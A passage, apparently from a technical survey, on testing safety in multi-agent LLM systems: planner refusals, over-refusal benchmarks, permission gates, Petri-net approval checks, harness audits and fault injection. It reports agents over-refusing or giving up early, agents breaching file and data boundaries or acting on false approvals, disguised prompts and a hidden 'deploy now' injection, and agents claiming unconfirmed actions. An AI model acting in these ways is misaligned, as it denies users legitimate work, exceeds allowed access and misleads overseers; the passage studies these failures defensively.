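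Liu and colleagues attribute the planner's protective effect to refusals. In a follow-up analysis of explicit requests, the GPT executor complied 6.3% of the time after the Claude planner refused and 78.6% of the time after the planner produced steps. If each of the 30 scenarios counts once, these percentages correspond to 1 of 16 cases and 11 of 14 cases.

The analysis shows that an executor usually follows a planner's refusal but can ignore it. It is weaker evidence that the planner's refusals caused the difference, because the planner probably refused the most obviously harmful requests, which the executor might have refused anyway.

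Refusals also can't account for the whole 23-point fall, which occurred with routine-sounding requests. The Claude planner refused only 8.9% of those requests, so even if every refusal prevented a case of compliance, refusals would explain only about nine points. Something else in the planner's output, perhaps added warnings or the change of format, must have produced most of the reduction.

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues replaced the message about approval with an instruction to evaluate the task independently, and compliance fell from 60.0% to 13.3% for GPT and from 60.0% to 23.3% for DeepSeek. The main experiment had only five harmless requests, too few to estimate how many legitimate tasks such an instruction would block.

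A more reliable design would have the planner return a refusal as a fixed value. The orchestrator's code would recognise that value and end the run instead of passing text to the executor. A tester can check this with a mock planner that always refuses. The executor should never receive a task, and the user should not be able to get around the refusal by sending the same request to a different agent.

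### Harmless parts that add up to harm

Sometimes every step is permitted but the combination is not. Suppose an airline lets its refund agent pay up to $100 per booking without approval. A customer asks for $90 because her flight was late, and later asks for another $90 on the same booking because her meal was cold. Each payment is below the limit, but together they come to $180, which exceeds it.

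A step contract that compares each payment with $100 would allow both. The airline needs a trace contract on the total for the booking, and code has to check it before the second payment. The first refund was permitted, so it doesn't make the later refusal unsafe. But a system that detects the problem only after paying the second refund has stopped too late.

The customer could also make the requests in separate conversations, or to two different agents. The trace of one run would then contain only one refund, so the program has to read the booking's refund history.

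Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that their benchmark has this weakness, because it checks each tool call separately. They cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which individually harmless tool calls combined into harmful sequences, with an attack success rate of over 90%.

### When refusal is unsafe

In a medical emergency, refusing to answer can be dangerous. If a patient describes chest pain to a follow-up service, a language model shouldn't improvise treatment advice, but replying that the service can't give medical advice may delay her care. The only suitable outcome is for the service to connect her with a person who can help.

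Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap*, describe Healink, a multi-agent system that answers patients' questions after they leave hospital. Its router sorts messages into four groups before any other agent sees them:

- Life-threatening problems, such as severe bleeding or suicidal thoughts, go straight to a human clinician.
- Invalid or malicious messages end the session with an explanation.
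- Routine medical questions go to the agent that handles the conversation.
- Administrative requests, such as appointments and bills, go to non-clinical services.

Fixed clinical indicators trigger the transfer to a clinician regardless of how the language model interprets the message. This ensures that an obvious emergency is transferred even if the model misjudges it. However, a patient may describe a heart attack in words the indicators don't cover, so testers need to include indirect and misspelled descriptions in their tests.

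The order of the checks matters too. Healink's memory agent ends the session if a message is about someone other than the registered patient. This sensibly protects medical records, but the session should not end that way when a child writes that her grandfather has collapsed. The emergency check has to come first, as it does in Healink, and has to detect emergencies that affect other people.

An emergency also changes the side-effect condition. The system must not prescribe a drug, but it must alert someone, which is itself a side effect. The test should confirm that a clinician received the alert, because an "escalated to clinician" message in the trace doesn't prove that one did. It should also include a case in which the first clinician doesn't respond.

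Guan and colleagues do not report how often the router misses emergencies or raises false alarms. In a blind comparison, physicians rated Healink's answers to follow-up questions above those of other physicians, and the tests of individual components covered memory and information retrieval. Neither experiment tested the router's safety, which remains a design claim.

### Systems that refuse too much

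Suppose a test contains 100 requests. Twenty must stop, and the other 80 should go ahead. The table compares four systems.

| System | Wrongly dispatched | Wrongly stopped | False dispatch rate | False block rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Refuses nothing | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Cautious | 1 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 5% | 30% | 75% |
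| Selective | 2 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 10% | 5% | 94% |

Refusing everything gives a perfect false dispatch rate, and refusing nothing gives more correct decisions than the cautious system makes.

The choice between the cautious and selective systems depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The cautious system prevents one more false dispatch but wrongly stops 20 more customers. That may be worthwhile if the false dispatch would send a large payment to a thief, but probably not if it would move someone to the wrong seat.

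These two rates still don't measure safe refusal, because they ignore how each run ends. Suppose the selective system stops 18 requests, rejects four that it should have handed to a person, and records no reason for another two. Only 12 of the 20 refusals are safe, so its safe refusal rate is 60%.

Excessive refusal also occurs in real experiments. *AgentGate* (Cheng, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested routers that can escalate a request, meaning reject or defer it for reasons such as safety, privacy or lack of authorisation. A model using ordinary tool calling escalated every request that needed it (recall 1.00), but about three-quarters of its escalations were unnecessary (precision 0.24). A router using keyword rules escalated none of the requests that needed it.

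In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error for agents with a narrow purpose. They wrote instructions for 21 agents, such as one that only helps patients book medical appointments. Each agent received 50 suitable questions and 3,351 general-knowledge questions outside its purpose. It also received disguised versions of the unsuitable questions, such as a fractions exercise presented as part of a compliance audit.

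Their score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates:

$$\text{operational safety} = \frac{2AR}{A + R}.$$

$A$ is the share of suitable questions that the agent accepts. $R$ is the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised unsuitable questions. An agent that refuses everything ($A = 0$) or accepts everything ($R = 0$) scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%.

The English results for six of the models were as follows.

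| Model | Accepts suitable questions | Refuses plain unsuitable questions | Refuses disguised ones | Operational safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5% |

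Qwen and Mistral make different mistakes, but their overall scores are too similar to show it. Qwen accepts nearly all suitable questions and most disguised unsuitable ones, while Mistral catches more of the disguised questions but rejects more than a quarter of the suitable ones.

Lei and colleagues conclude that every model they evaluated is highly unsafe by this standard. That conclusion fits most of the open-weight models but is hard to reconcile with scores above 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. However, the researchers got a coding question past GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 by disguising it further, so a determined attack could still succeed against a model with a high score. All three closed models in the table date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

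Most of the unsuitable questions were also harmless. An appointment agent that answers a fractions exercise has acted outside its purpose, but this doesn't show that it would change a patient's record. The agents only wrote text, so the benchmark can't detect when an agent politely refuses a request but takes the forbidden action anyway.

Accepting one unsuitable request can make an agent less likely to refuse later ones. After a human-resources agent built on Llama 3.3 accepted one disguised unsuitable question, its refusal rate for undisguised ones fell from 99.6% to 53.0%. Testers should therefore include unsuitable requests late in a conversation, especially after the agent has already accepted one.

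Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder after each question that told the model to return to its original instructions. Llama 3.3's refusals of disguised questions rose from 4.2% to 85.4%, and it still accepted 98.3% of suitable questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusals rose from 37.3% to 93.8%, but its acceptance of suitable questions fell from 96.7% to 56.6%, so the same reminder made its overall score worse. Gupta and colleagues had a similar problem when they altered models' internal activity to encourage refusal. They could eliminate almost all unsafe tool calls only by making the alteration so strong that it also suppressed legitimate calls or damaged the models' output.

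An agent can also stop too soon without refusing anything. In τ²-bench's telephone-support tasks, the agent has to guide a customer through repairs on her own phone. According to *Think Before You Act* (2026), the main failure in these tasks is giving up too early. Handing the customer to a person counts as a false block if the agent still had permitted steps that would have fixed the phone, even if the handoff looks cautious in the trace.

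## Enforced control: permissions, checks before actions and human approval

An agent that refuses every forbidden request in a test may still carry one out later, because the model's output can vary between runs. Enforced control uses code outside the model to block a class of actions regardless of that output. For example, an airline can instruct its FAQ agent never to change seats, or it can make the booking system reject seat updates from that agent. Both versions may pass the same test, but only the second limits the damage if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

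### Good behaviour and enforced limits

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, measured what models request and what the system carries out. Their simulated tasks involve protected actions, such as paying an expense claim. In one experiment with 48 tasks, some approvals came with an invalid proof of authority. Llama 4 Maverick requested the protected action anyway in 54.2% of these trials, Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. Code in the tool checked each proof and carried out none of these requests.

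Claude's zero and the tool's zero are different kinds of evidence. Claude's was observed in one version of the model on one set of tasks, and new wording or a new release could change it. The tool's zero follows from its code, which is written to reject every invalid proof, so more trials wouldn't change it, provided that the check works and every request goes through it.

Testers therefore need different methods for the model and the gate. They have to run the model many times with varied requests to learn how it behaves, and repeat the tests after each update. To test the gate, they can replace the model with a mock agent that attempts every forbidden call, so they don't have to wait for a real model to attempt one. They also need to look for ways around the gate, such as a second tool with the same effect or a password that lets an agent reach the database directly. Switching the gate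 off shows how much depends on it, as the removal of RouteBR's code check did.

The model's behaviour matters even with a good gate, because code enforces only the rules that somebody has written. A model that often attempts forbidden actions is more likely to find a gap in those rules, so testers should report attempted and completed actions separately.

### A permission set for each agent

Paduraru and colleagues give each agent $i$ a permission set $\mathcal{K}_i$. It lists the services the agent may call, the range of values it may pass to them and how often it may call them. Each action $a_t$ needs certain permissions, written $\mathrm{cap}(a_t)$. The acting agent $i_t$ may take the action only if its set contains all of them:

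$$\mathrm{Allow}(a_t, i_t) = 1 \iff \mathrm{cap}(a_t) \subseteq \mathcal{K}_{i_t}.$$

Suppose the airline help desk has these permission sets:

- Triage may hand a passenger to the FAQ agent or the seat-booking agent.
- The FAQ agent may look up stored answers and hand a passenger back to triage.
- The seat-booking agent may update a seat, assign seats in economy and hand a passenger back to triage.

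A passenger asks to move from 12C to 7A. The call to change the seat needs two permissions, one to update a seat and one to assign a seat in economy. The seat-booking agent has both, so $\mathrm{Allow} = 1$. Triage has neither, so the code would block the same call from triage. If the passenger asks for 2A in business class, the call needs permission to assign a business seat. The seat-booking agent doesn't have it, so $\mathrm{Allow} = 0$ even though the right agent is using the right tool.

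In the framework, every proposed action also goes through a policy mediator, a program that allows, rewrites or blocks it. The mediator would allow the move to 7A and block triage's attempt. It could rewrite the request for 2A as a request for a staff member's approval. Other rewrites remove private data from a message or bring a value within a permitted range.

Rewriting an action can mislead the user. Suppose a passenger asks for a $180 refund, and the mediator reduces it to the agent's limit of $100. If the mediator doesn't report the change to the agent, the agent may tell her that $180 is on its way. The mediator should return the real amount to the agent, the trace should record both versions, and a test should compare the agent's reply with the payment. Blocking is safer when the changed action would no longer be what the user asked for.

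Paduraru and colleagues suggest measuring what these controls add by running the same tasks without a mediator, with one, and with a mediator plus permission sets. Testers would count how often the mediator allows, rewrites and blocks, with separate figures for malicious and harmless requests. Without separate figures, a 20% block rate could mean that the mediator stops attacks or that it obstructs customers.

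### Why checks on single actions miss forbidden sequences

A permission check evaluates one action at a time, so it would miss the two $90 refunds that together exceed the airline's limit, or a refund paid before the agent verified the customer. To catch these, code has to record what has already happened.

*Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical cases in which an agent violates a requirement without an attacker. In the first, an agent that divides capacity on a 5G network repeatedly lowers the priority of the share reserved for public safety. Each change passes its own check, but together the changes make the network miss a required recovery deadline. In the second, a hospital agent brings forward several discharges, each for a good reason, and the total observation time falls below what the care rules require. Lotfi and colleagues add that existing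 checks mostly cover one agent, so they can miss a violation that several agents commit together.

In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu (2026) design a gate that keeps the necessary record in a Petri net. A Petri net has places that hold marks, which work like counters or tickets. Each action takes marks from some places and adds marks to others, and can happen only if the marks it needs are there.

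Their example is an agent that releases software. It plans a change, runs tests and a security scan, gets a person's approval and starts the release. Each approval adds one mark to a place, and each release uses one up. The number of unused approvals, $M$, is

$$M = M_0 + \text{approvals given} - \text{releases started} \ge 0,$$

where $M_0$ is the number at the start. If $M_0 = 0$, the agent can never start more releases than people have approved. A simple "approved" flag would not guarantee this, because the agent could use the same flag twice.

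With suitable places, the net excludes these ordering and counting errors:

- starting a release before anyone has approved it;
- using one approval for two releases;
- letting two agents hold a lock that only one may hold;
- making more tool calls than the budget allows.

The wording of a request makes no difference. If an attacker hides the instruction "deploy now" in a bug report, the model may propose a release, but the approval mark will still be missing.

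A second component, the supervisor, refuses actions that could lead to trouble the gate can't stop later. Suppose an incident freezes all releases after the agent has started one. If started releases always go live automatically, this one could go live during the freeze. Gu and Zhu calculated that, with this design, a safe supervisor would have to refuse every release. Adding a separate "publish" step, which the supervisor could refuse, solved the problem. Testers should therefore find the last step at which code can still prevent a side effect and check that it has a gate.

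### What the Petri net does not catch

The net tracks which actions occur, in what order and how often, but not everything they contain. Suppose the seat-booking agent may send one confirmation email after each seat change, and an attacker persuades the agent to include another passenger's phone number in that email. The net allows the email because the agent sends only one, at the permitted time. The net would block the leak only if the leak required an action that wasn't permitted at that point, such as sending a second email.

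A separate program, the validator, has to check the email's text and recipient. Gu and Zhu include a validator in their design but do not analyse how well it works.

They prove that the gate is safe for the net. For the proof to hold for the real system as well, four assumptions must be true:

1. The net starts in the right state, for example without an approval that nobody gave.
2. The net keeps matching the real system. A call that deletes the live database must not count as deleting a test copy.
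3. The list of forbidden states covers every unsafe outcome.
4. Every consequential action goes through the gate, and the gate learns of every relevant outside event, such as an incident.

Testers can try to break each assumption. Gu and Zhu think the interface, which translates real tool calls into actions in the net, is the part most prone to error.

They also simulated the release agent, with 10,000 runs per setting. A script stood in for the language model and sometimes proposed a permitted action too early. Even without an attack, about 15% of runs with no gate ended in an unauthorised release. A simulated classifier for malicious requests didn't reduce this figure, because a premature request needn't be malicious. The Petri-net gate prevented every unauthorised release and still let the script finish every task, though it refused about 1.5 harmless proposals per run. But the script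 always continued correctly after a refusal, whereas a real model might repeat the request or give up.

### HarnessAudit: boundaries in complete runs

*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current systems keep to their permissions by auditing harnesses, the programs that run the models, give them tools and pass messages between them. Its benchmark, HarnessAudit-Bench, has 210 tasks in eight domains: finance, online shopping, healthcare, office work, social interaction, daily life, legal compliance and software engineering. The tasks involve 4.6 agents on average. The requests are harmless, but an agent can still open the wrong record or share too much information.

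The audit program records every tool call, resource access and message, and it applies its hidden rules after the run ends. It has three measures:

- Boundary compliance covers the tools agents use, the files and records they open, and the information they share.
- Execution fidelity covers whether their actions are valid and how much of the task they complete.
- System stability covers how they cope with hidden malicious instructions, unclear goals and tool errors.

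Liu and colleagues combine these into one score:

$$\text{overall} = B \times (0.7C + 0.15V + 0.15S).$$

$B$ is the boundary score, $C$ task completion, $V$ the validity of actions and $S$ stability. Multiplying by $B$ makes it harder for a system to make up for broken boundaries by completing more tasks. But a system that breaks a rule can still earn a partial score, so this measure can't replace a contract that fails the run outright.

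The table gives results for five of the ten combinations of model and harness. The OpenClaw harness works with models from several companies. Claude Code is Anthropic's own harness, and Codex is OpenAI's.

| Model and harness | Tools | Files and records | Shared information | Task completion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
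| GPT-5.4, Codex | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.29 |

The paper's text gives 0.32 as the best overall score, but its results table gives 0.41 for Gemini, which agrees with the formula.

Gemini completed the least of the five but kept to its boundaries best. Results also depended on the harness. GPT-5.4 completed more in Codex than in OpenClaw but broke more boundaries, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the larger number of actions it took. Claude Opus 4.6 completed more and broke fewer boundaries in Claude Code. A boundary score therefore applies to a model and harness together, and a developer who changes either needs to repeat the test.

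In all ten combinations, the score for files and records was the lowest of the three boundary scores. Agents usually chose a plausible tool but used it on the wrong file or record. A list of permitted tools can't prevent this. The seat-booking agent needs its seat-update tool, so its permission also has to specify which passenger's booking it may change.

Liu and colleagues also compared single-agent and multi-agent set-ups:

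| Set-up | Tools | Files and records | Sharing only permitted information | Contacting only permitted agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.91 | 0.85 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Several agents | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

Agents mostly contacted the right other agents but sent them too much information. This mistake is easy to make with the OpenAI Agents SDK, because a handoff passes on the whole conversation unless the developer adds a filter.

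Systems with several agents may score lower partly because they face stricter rules. If the FAQ agent changes a seat, it breaks a boundary between roles, but a single agent that holds every tool can't make that mistake. Because the audit takes place after each run, it doesn't show how many violations a check before each action would have prevented.

### When agents treat a message as an approval

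An agent can also make a mistake by treating another agent's message as permission. Zhu and colleagues distinguish between passing on a message, having the authority to approve an action, and being able to carry it out. Suppose one agent tells another that a $100 expense has been approved. If the first agent has no authority to approve expenses, its message is only a claim, and the second agent should verify the approval before paying.

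The researchers tested this with pairs of cases in which the agent saw the same claim, but a hidden record confirmed it in one case and contradicted it in the other. The agent couldn't tell which case it was in, but it could choose a safe step such as asking for confirmation.

In 60 tasks with false, unsigned claims, Llama requested the protected action 98.3% of the time, Nemotron 50.0% and Claude never. Showing the sender's verified identity, without giving the sender any authority to approve, reduced Nemotron's rate to zero and left the other two unchanged. Adding metadata that conferred no authority, in place of the verified identity, raised Nemotron's rate to 83.3%. These figures count only requests, since no tool ran in this experiment.

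Claude was less cautious in another experiment, in which the claim came with authenticated, delegated authority. Compared with unsigned claims, its rate of requests based on false claims rose by 33 to 42 percentage points, and its rate for true claims rose by similar amounts. Claude couldn't see the record in either case, so the signature made it trust the message more without helping it tell true claims from false ones.

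The path a message took mattered little when its final wording stayed the same. None of 27 comparisons showed a clear difference of ten points or more. When agents along the way could rewrite the message, the effect of changing the path depended on the model. Under one approval rule, switching from one path to another reduced how often false claims led to completed actions by 33.3 points with GPT-5.4, but increased it by 6.7 points with Llama. Testers should therefore save the exact message the acting agent receives.

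Code that checks signatures has a limit of its own, since an authorised person or program can sign a false claim. Zhu and colleagues measure the protection against this by the smallest number of approvers an attacker would have to control:

$$\kappa = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} |Q|,$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every group whose joint approval is enough. If one signature is enough, $\kappa = 1$. If any two of three approvers must sign, $\kappa = 2$. This assumes that each approver controls a separate credential and that honest approvers don't sign unsupported claims.

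### How to test human approval

Lotfi and colleagues point out that an agent can make thousands of tool calls while a person reviews only a handful of decisions. A system therefore has to select which actions need approval. Paduraru and colleagues suggest labelling high-impact actions, such as payments, deletions and emails, in advance. Suppose the airline requires a person's approval for any refund above $100, and the refund agent proposes to pay $180.

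The request has to reach a person, so a tester can check that it appears in a reviewer's queue and that no money moves before the reviewer decides. If nobody answers, the refund should remain unpaid and the passenger should learn of the delay. Another agent's claim that "the supervisor approved this" must not release the money. In Gu and Zhu's design, a human decision can take effect only through an authenticated connection to the gate.

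The reviewer also needs enough information to decide, so the request should show the amount, the booking, the account that will receive the money, the reason and any earlier refunds. These facts should come from the airline's records, because a refund agent that has misread the case may write a convincing but wrong summary. To test the reviewers, the airline can mix in requests with known faults, such as a duplicate refund, and count how many they reject. It should also count the good requests they reject.

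This test needs real reviewers. Zhu and colleagues used simulated approvers, and Gu and Zhu used a script that approved every release, so neither experiment measured human judgement. Gu and Zhu's safety guarantee also doesn't cover cases where a person approves something malicious.

Finally, the approval must apply only to the exact action the person saw. In Zhu and colleagues' scheme, each proof specifies the action, the object, its version and the period in which the approval is valid. Gu and Zhu attach a digest, a short code computed from the contents of the approved software. If someone changes the software, its digest changes and the approval no longer applies.

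After a reviewer approves the $180 refund, a tester can try these payments:

| Attempt | Correct result |
|---|---|
| $810 to the approved account | Refuse |
| $180 to another account | Refuse |
| $180 to the approved account, after the approval expires | Refuse |
| $180 to the approved account, in time | Pay |
| The same payment again | Refuse |

The test should include the successful payment because a gate that refuses everything would pass the other four checks. If the airline requires two approvers, the tester should also try submitting one person's signature twice.

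A valid approval can still rest on outdated facts. Zhu and colleagues note that their time check covers the age of the proof, not whether the facts behind it are still true. Another agent may have refunded the passenger while the reviewer was deciding, so the code should check the refund history again just before it pays.

### The cost of stricter gates

Requiring more approvals can stop legitimate work. In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, any two of three approvers had to sign, and Claude went ahead in only 0.8% of cases where the claim was true. In a separate experiment that included the same rule, Llama completed every legitimate action. The researchers had selected Llama partly because it behaved as expected in a trial run, so its result doesn't show that the rule is usually harmless. Testers need to measure how much legitimate work the rule stops with the model they plan to use.

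Refusals also use up model calls, because an agent often tries again. A stricter gate can sometimes reduce them. Gu and Zhu's release agent can run its tests and its security scan in either order. Suppose that after running the tests first, it asks to release the software too early 90% of the time. The most permissive safe gate refuses each early request, which adds an average of 4.4 refusals per run. A stricter gate requires the scan to come first, so the agent never gets to the point of making those requests. This gate adds only about 1.2 refusals per run.

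With Gu and Zhu's settings, the stricter order is worthwhile only if the agent asks too early more than about 72% of the time. They calculated these figures assuming that a refusal doesn't change what the agent is likely to propose next.

Real models can respond to a refusal if it comes with useful information. After 257 refusals, Zhu and colleagues gave the models an up-to-date record of the facts, and the models chose a safe next step every time. However, Gu and Zhu warn that an attacker can learn protected information from what a gate refuses. For example, if a stranger tries to change someone's seat, the reply "This booking belongs to another passenger" confirms that the booking exists. The system can avoid this by replying "I can't make that change" and recording the full reason in the trace.

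## Containment: what happens after a component fails

Permission checks can stop an agent from taking a forbidden action, but they don't prevent component failures, such as the reservation database timing out during a permitted seat change. A system contains a fault if it detects the fault, takes corrective action and still ends the run with every contract satisfied.

### The containment condition

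Paduraru and colleagues write the requirements for detection and correction as

$$\forall t:\ \mathrm{Fault}_t \Rightarrow \exists t' \in [t, t+w]:\ \big(\mathrm{Detect}_{t'} \wedge \exists t'' \in [t', t'+w']:\ \mathrm{Mitigate}_{t''}\big).$$

$\mathrm{Fault}_t$ is true if a fault occurs at step $t$. $\mathrm{Detect}_{t'}$ is true if the trace shows that the system detected it at step $t'$, and $\mathrm{Mitigate}_{t''}$ is true if the system took corrective action at step $t''$, such as retrying, using another service, asking the user or escalating to a person. The system has $w$ steps to detect the fault and then $w'$ steps to act. The final reply and the whole trace must also satisfy every contract that applies to them.

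Suppose $w = 2$ and $w' = 3$, and the airline's seat-update tool times out at step 4. The system must detect the timeout by step 6. If it detects it at step 5, it must act by step 8.

In one run, the orchestrator records the timeout at step 5, tries again at step 7 and gets a confirmation before the agent replies. In another, the second attempt also fails, so the agent tells the passenger that her seat hasn't changed and transfers her to a member of staff. The system contains the fault in both runs, although only the first passenger gets her seat. It does not contain the fault in a third run, because the agent ignores the timeout and writes, "Done. You're in 7A."

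The formula alone is lenient because any corrective action satisfies it, even a useless one. The windows are also measured in steps, so an agent could make a payment based on a wrong value before the system detects the fault. The contracts have to cover these cases, for example by requiring code to check the amount against the airline's records before every payment.

The containment rate is the share of injected faults that meet all the requirements. Paduraru and colleagues also suggest reporting separately how often a final reply breaks a policy contract after a fault. Otherwise the results would not distinguish an incomplete answer from a leaked phone number.

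### Injecting faults on purpose

Many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous for testers to wait for them in a live system, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out. Testers therefore cause them deliberately, which engineers call fault injection. In Paduraru and colleagues' framework, faults enter at three places:

- **Tools:** the test program delays a reply, drops it, corrupts it, changes its format or returns an old copy. The seat-booking agent might receive a seat map from an hour ago.
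- **Retrieval:** the program reorders the documents that an agent looks up, adds near-duplicates or cuts them short. The FAQ agent might see last year's baggage rules above the current ones.
- **Shared memory:** the program inserts an untrusted note, reorders entries or makes two agents write to the same field at once. One agent might overwrite the flight number that another is about to use.

The program saves the random seed, the tools' replies and the timing of each fault, so engineers can repeat the failure after they change the system.

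*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that injects faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. Its developers are still working on memory and coordination faults, and users have to compare the traces from normal and fault-injected runs themselves.

### Finding the smallest disturbance that breaks a contract

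A tester can also search for the weakest point in a system. Paduraru and colleagues define this as finding the cheapest disturbance $\delta$ that makes a run fail:

$$\delta^\star \in \arg\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathrm{cost}(\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Fail}(\tau(x, \delta, \Pi)) = 1.$$

$\Delta$ is the set of disturbances the tester allows, $x$ the task, $\Pi$ the policy that governs the agents' actions and $\tau$ the resulting trace. The cost of a disturbance at one step is

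$$\mathrm{cost}(\delta_t) = c_{\text{tok}}\,|\Delta\text{tokens}| + c_{\text{hook}}\,n_{\text{hooks}} + c_{\text{mag}}\,\eta.$$

The first term counts changed tokens in the text, and the second counts the places where the test program interferes, for instance by forcing a timeout. In the third, $\eta$ measures how much the program alters a reply. The tester chooses the three weights $c$, adds up the weighted terms over all steps and sets a budget $B$ that the total may not exceed.

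Suppose a contract says that an agent may confirm a seat change only if the seat-update tool has confirmed it. The tester sets $c_{\text{tok}} = 0.1$, $c_{\text{hook}} = 2$ and $c_{\text{mag}} = 4$, and lets $\eta$ be the share of fields removed from a tool's reply. The search tries four disturbances:

| Disturbance | Cost | Contract broken? |
|---|---|---|
| Add ten tokens of small talk to the passenger's message | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | No |
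| Make the seat-update tool time out once | 2 × 1 = 2 | No, because the retry works |
| Remove the status field, one of four, from the tool's reply | 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 3 | Yes |
| Make the tool time out twice | 2 × 2 = 4 | Yes |

The missing status field has the lowest cost of the failures, at 3. The agent apparently treats any reply without an error message as a success, so the developer should have the code require explicit confirmation.

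With a budget of 2.5, the search would have found nothing, even though the fault was there. The ranking also depends on the weights. If the tester sets $c_{\text{hook}}$ to 1 and $c_{\text{mag}}$ to 8, the missing field still has a cost of 3, but the two timeouts have a total cost of only 2 and become the lowest-cost failure. A cost is therefore meaningful only with its weights, which should reflect how likely each disturbance is in real use.

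For larger sets of disturbances, the search can be random, evolutionary or guided by a program that learns from earlier results. None of these methods is certain to find the smallest disturbance that causes a failure. Because agents' behavior varies between runs, a contract may break by chance, so the tester should repeat the task with and without the disturbance and compare the failure rates.

### MAST, a catalogue of observed failures

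A tester needs to know which faults are worth injecting. One source is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues developed by closely analysing 150 traces (*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, 2025). Their full dataset has more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven multi-agent frameworks.

MAST lists 14 types of failure in three categories. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, summarises the categories as problems in the system's design, misalignment between agents and weak verification of the task. The types include repeating a step, losing the conversation history, failing to ask for clarification and ignoring another agent's input.

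The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If annotators would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means that they actually agreed 94% of the time. This shows that people can apply the labels consistently, but not that the list is complete.

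*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies ways agents can fail that MAST doesn't list. MAST is based on systems that share an orchestrator and a workspace, whereas agents that belong to different owners may keep their information private. One agent may then never discover, for example, that another has the ability it needs. A company whose agents deal with a supplier's agents should add these cases to its tests.

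MAST also describes failures that had already happened. It can't show how often a system would recover from a particular fault, which injection experiments measure.

### MAS-FIRE: detection, repair and the final result

The closest earlier study to OrchestraBench's fault experiments is by Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*. They injected 15 types of fault by changing agents' prompts, rewriting their outputs and misdirecting their messages. They tested three systems, each with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3:

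- MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence of roles that share a pool of messages.
- Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge agent sends faulty answers back for correction.
- Camel has two agents that work through a simulated shopping task together.

Three measures follow a fault through a run:

$$O = \frac{\text{runs with a response to the fault}}{\text{all injected runs}}, \quad L = \frac{\text{runs with the fault repaired}}{\text{runs with a response}}, \quad S = \frac{\text{runs with the task completed}}{\text{runs with a response}}.$$

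Suppose a tester injects 100 faults. The system responds to 60, repairs 45 and completes the task in 30 of the runs with a response. Then $O = 0.60$, $L = 0.75$ and $S = 0.50$. At least 15 tasks failed even after a repair, perhaps because another agent had already used the wrong value. $L$ and $S$ leave out the 40 faults that the system did not respond to, so reporting only those two would make the system look safer than it is.

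Jia and colleagues also calculated a robustness score, the number of tasks completed under a fault divided by the number completed without one. Faulty plans reduced MetaGPT's score to 43.84% with DeepSeek-V3 and 55.90% with GPT-5, while Table-Critic stayed above 89% with both models. When information went missing, Camel scored about 67% and MetaGPT more than 90%, because MetaGPT's later agents could find the information in the shared pool. MetaGPT also scored above 93% when messages were duplicated, sent in circles or sent to the wrong agents. Ordinary code in MetaGPT filters such messages before they reach a model.

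Jia and colleagues credit Table-Critic's loop of checking and correction for its resistance to bad plans. That is plausible, but each system worked on its own kind of task, so the difference could come from the tasks rather than the design. The scores also come from single runs. Camel completed only 37.8% of its tasks with GPT-5 in the fault-free run, and a second fault-free run would probably fail some of the tasks that the first completed. Part of Camel's apparent loss under a fault may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

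The most surprising result came from a fault called blind trust, in which the researchers told Table-Critic's judge to trust the other agent's answers unconditionally, then put errors into those answers. The robustness score was 6.32% with GPT-5, which obeyed the corrupted instruction, and 70.61% with DeepSeek-V3, which often ignored it and challenged the errors.

This shows that a checker can stop working when somebody changes its prompt, which is another reason to write checks in code where possible. It doesn't make DeepSeek-V3 the safer choice, since a model that ignores a bad instruction may also ignore a spending limit.

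### OrchestraBench: five faults in a chain of calculations

Chen and colleagues, whose routing test compared keyword rules with a language model, also based a fault experiment on MAST. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through a chain of calculations, each using the previous result. The researchers injected five types of fault through the prompts, with 30 runs for each type. A run succeeded only if its final number was exactly right.

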